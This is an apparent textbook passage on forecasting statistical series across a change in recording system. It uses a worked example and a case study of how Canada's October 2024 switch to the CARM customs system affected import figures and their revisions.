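Here $L_T$ is today's level, β is the full shift of 200, $p$ is the share of volume on the new system, and $h$ is the number of months ahead. If the share rises from 40 per cent to 55, 75 and then 100 per cent, the forecasts are 1,110, 1,150 and 1,200.

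The share must be measured in events, not offices. For example, the number of Canadian airports with kiosks is a poor guide to the share of travellers using them, because airports differ so much in size. An office that switches partway through a month counts only from the day it switches. If every office switched on the 21st of a 31-day month, the new system would cover 11 days and the expected count would be 1,071.

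A forecaster who doesn't know the full shift can estimate it by dividing the rise by the share switched so far, which gives 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200. Dividing also magnifies the noise, so after four months at 40 per cent the standard error of this estimate is 77, compared with 31 after four months of a complete switch. The forecast for the completed system is 1,200 ± 190. Its typical error is 97, compared with 137 for a forecast that stays at today's level of 1,080. Staying at today's level would be more accurate only if the full shift were smaller than about 116.

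Separate figures for the offices that have switched give a more precise estimate of the full shift, because they exclude noise from the other offices. If each office's noise is independent and its variance is proportional to the office's volume, the standard error falls from 77 to 49.

Both estimates assume that the remaining offices will gain as much as the first ones did. If the offices with the worst paper records switched first, the others may gain only 10 per cent, and the final level would then be 1,140.

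### When the schedule is uncertain

Rollouts often run late, so the switch may be unfinished in the target month. The forecaster can list the possible states of the rollout in that month, give each a probability, make a forecast for each, and average the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.

| State of the rollout in the target month | Probability | Share switched | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
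| On time | 50% | 100% | 1,200 |
| Delayed | 30% | 70% | 1,140 |
| Stalled | 20% | 40% | 1,080 |

The weighted average is 1,158. The scenarios differ from it by 42, 18 and 78, which adds about 2,200 to the variance. If the forecaster knows the full shift and has estimated today's level from four months of data, the range is 1,158 ± 160.

The weighted average of 1,158 gives the lowest expected squared error, but it doesn't match the level in any of the three scenarios. A planner who can wait for news of the rollout may find the three separate forecasts more useful.

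### Why the first months can mislead

Even after a complete switch, the first figures may not reflect the new level. Suppose staff leave 100 of the first month's reports unprocessed. If the agency dates events by when they happened, the first month's published figure is 100 too low until the agency revises it. If it dates them by when staff process them, the first month's figure is 100 too low and the next month's is 100 too high. Double counting pushes the figures up until the overlap between the systems ends, as it did with UK imports in early 2022.

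Staff learning produces a slower distortion. If the shift is 120, 160, 180 and 190 in the first four months and eventually reaches 200, the four-month average is nearly 40 below the final shift. Noise would hide that pattern in the example, so the forecaster has to ask the agency whether staff are still learning.

### Canada's new customs system

Canada's import statistics come from customs declarations. On 21 October 2024 the Canada Border Services Agency switched to a new system called CARM, which brought a new declaration form, new filing deadlines and automatic penalties for late filing. Many declarations then reached the statistical agency too late for the monthly release.

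Statistics Canada's *Canadian international merchandise trade, October 2024* (2024) put imports at C$65.1 billion after adding estimates for the missing declarations to most product categories. The agency told users to expect significant revisions. It made much more limited estimates in its separate, detailed customs-basis series, where it put a placeholder in a category called special transactions and left the ordinary product categories incomplete.

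Readers can check the early totals using successive editions of Statistics Canada's *Merchandise trade* table and its table *Canada's international trade in goods and services*. The figures are seasonally adjusted and in millions of Canadian dollars.

| Month | First published | One release later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 65,141 | 65,226 | +0.1% |
| November 2024 | 66,429 | 67,183 | +1.1% |
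| December 2024 | 68,755 | 68,933 | +0.3% |

Revisions changed the totals little, although the November revision raised that month's growth from 1.8 to 2.8 per cent. First revisions to later months were of similar size. Statistics Canada left its figure for October 2025 imports essentially unchanged (*Canadian international merchandise trade, November 2025*, 2026) and raised its figure for November 2025 by about 0.6 per cent (*December 2025* release, 2026). These months are an imperfect comparison because late declarations were still a larger problem than before the switch.

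By January 2026, Statistics Canada had raised the October 2024 total to 65,606 million, 0.7 per cent above the first figure. It had raised exports for the same month by 1.2 per cent, even though exports do not depend on Canadian import declarations.

The first figures for the product categories were much less reliable than the first total. Imports of electronic and electrical equipment were revised up by 8.2 per cent, from 6,928 million to 7,499 million, while motor vehicles and parts were revised down by 5.1 per cent and energy products by 7.4 per cent. The total changed by only 465 million, but the changes in the 13 categories add up to about 2,700 million if their signs are ignored. A forecaster could have used the first total almost unchanged, but a forecast for electronics would have started from a level 571 million too low.

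Late declarations do not explain all of this. Statistics Canada's *Notes on the monthly release of Canadian international merchandise trade* lists corrected forms, reclassified goods and new seasonal factors as other causes of revisions, and the agency updates its seasonal adjustment every year. The electronics figure had already risen by 229 million one release later, which is consistent with late declarations. The motor vehicles figure rose slightly in that release and fell only afterwards, so something else probably explains most of its fall.

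Statistics Canada's *Reference Guide to Canadian International Merchandise Trade Statistics* (2025) explains that the agency assigns late records to the month of the transaction, so the late filings mainly affected the early figures and not the final level. A forecaster who added a step variable in October 2024 would therefore have risked mistaking real change for a recording effect. Imports rose by 6 per cent between September and December, but the Canadian dollar was falling, which raises the Canadian-dollar value of imports priced in US dollars. Statistics Canada's *Canadian international merchandise trade, December 2024* put December's growth at 2.3 per cent in Canadian dollars and 0.4 per cent in US dollars.

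The delays also lasted far longer than a few months. Two years after the switch, the Institut de la statistique du Québec still warned that the latest import data were incomplete, in a notice on its *International trade (monthly data by sections)* page for the release of 18 November 2026.

### Giving doubtful months less weight

A forecaster can treat a doubtful month as an ordinary month with extra noise. If $\tau_t$ is the typical size of the distortion in month $t$, and it could go in either direction, the best weight for a steady level is proportional to

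$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \tau_t^2}$$

If the first electronic figure, 1,150, could be off by about 120, its weight is 1/18,000, one-fifth of the 1/3,600 given to each of the others. The forecast then rises from 1,200 to about 1,213.

Dropping the month altogether gives 1,217 and costs little. If the figure was sound after all, the typical error rises only from 67 to 69. If it was 120 too low, keeping it at full weight would raise the typical error to 73. Dropping one month out of $n$ improves the forecast when its distortion is larger than

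$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

which is 69 events with four months. This is the break-even rule for a shift, with the doubtful month in place of the old data.

The rule does not apply when some of one month's reports are counted in the next month. The agency would also publish the first two electronic figures, 1,150 and 1,260, if it had received 1,205 reports in each month but processed 55 of the first month's reports late. In that case, the average of the two figures is correct, and dropping only the first month would make the forecast 17 too high. The forecaster should keep both months or drop both.

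The newest month may also deserve less weight, although forecasters usually give it the most. If month 64 is 100 too low because reports are still arriving, the naïve forecast will be 100 too low, while the four-month average will be 25 too low.

If the forecaster knows how much is missing, correcting the figure is better than down-weighting it. A count of 1,080 that covers 90 per cent of reports implies a full count of 1,200. But the forecaster must first check whether the agency has already made this correction. Statistics Canada's main import series includes estimates for late declarations, so scaling it up again would count them twice.

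### Which version of the figure is the target?

A month can have several published values because the figures are revised. Suppose first releases under the electronic system leave out 3 per cent of reports, which the agency adds a month later. If the final level is 1,200, the right forecast for month 65 is 1,164 for the first release and 1,200 for the revised figure. Using either forecast for the other figure adds a bias of 36.

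A downloaded series often mixes the two versions, with the latest month as a first release and the earlier months already revised. Someone forecasting first releases therefore needs a record of the figures the agency originally published. Statistics Canada, for example, maintains a "real-time" data table for its trade series.

The size of a typical revision depends on the series. Statistics Canada (2026) raised its figure for April 2026 imports from C$72.4 billion to C$73.0 billion. It raised exports from C$75.2 billion to C$76.4 billion, mainly because actual data replaced estimates of crude oil exports. A forecaster can widen the forecast range by adding the variance of past revisions, but revisions may be larger after a switch than before it.

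Agencies can also restate the old months, as the ONS did when it raised its 2021 figures for UK imports from the EU. HMRC did not adjust its figures, so the two series broke at different dates. A forecaster who dated the break from one series and took the data from the other would have misplaced the step variable by a year.

Combining files from different dates causes a similar error. Suppose the agency in the example restates its paper months from 1,000 to 1,200. A forecaster who follows earlier notes and adds another 200 will put those months at 1,400 and create a false fall of 200.

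A restatement can change the forecast if the agency adjusts the new months rather than the old ones. If it publishes month 65 on the old paper basis, the figure will be about 1,000, not 1,200. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the probability-weighted average is 1,180, but few outcomes would be typical of both cases. The forecaster should give two forecasts, 1,200 ± 131 if the current basis stays and about 1,000 if the agency returns to the paper basis, and say how likely each one is.
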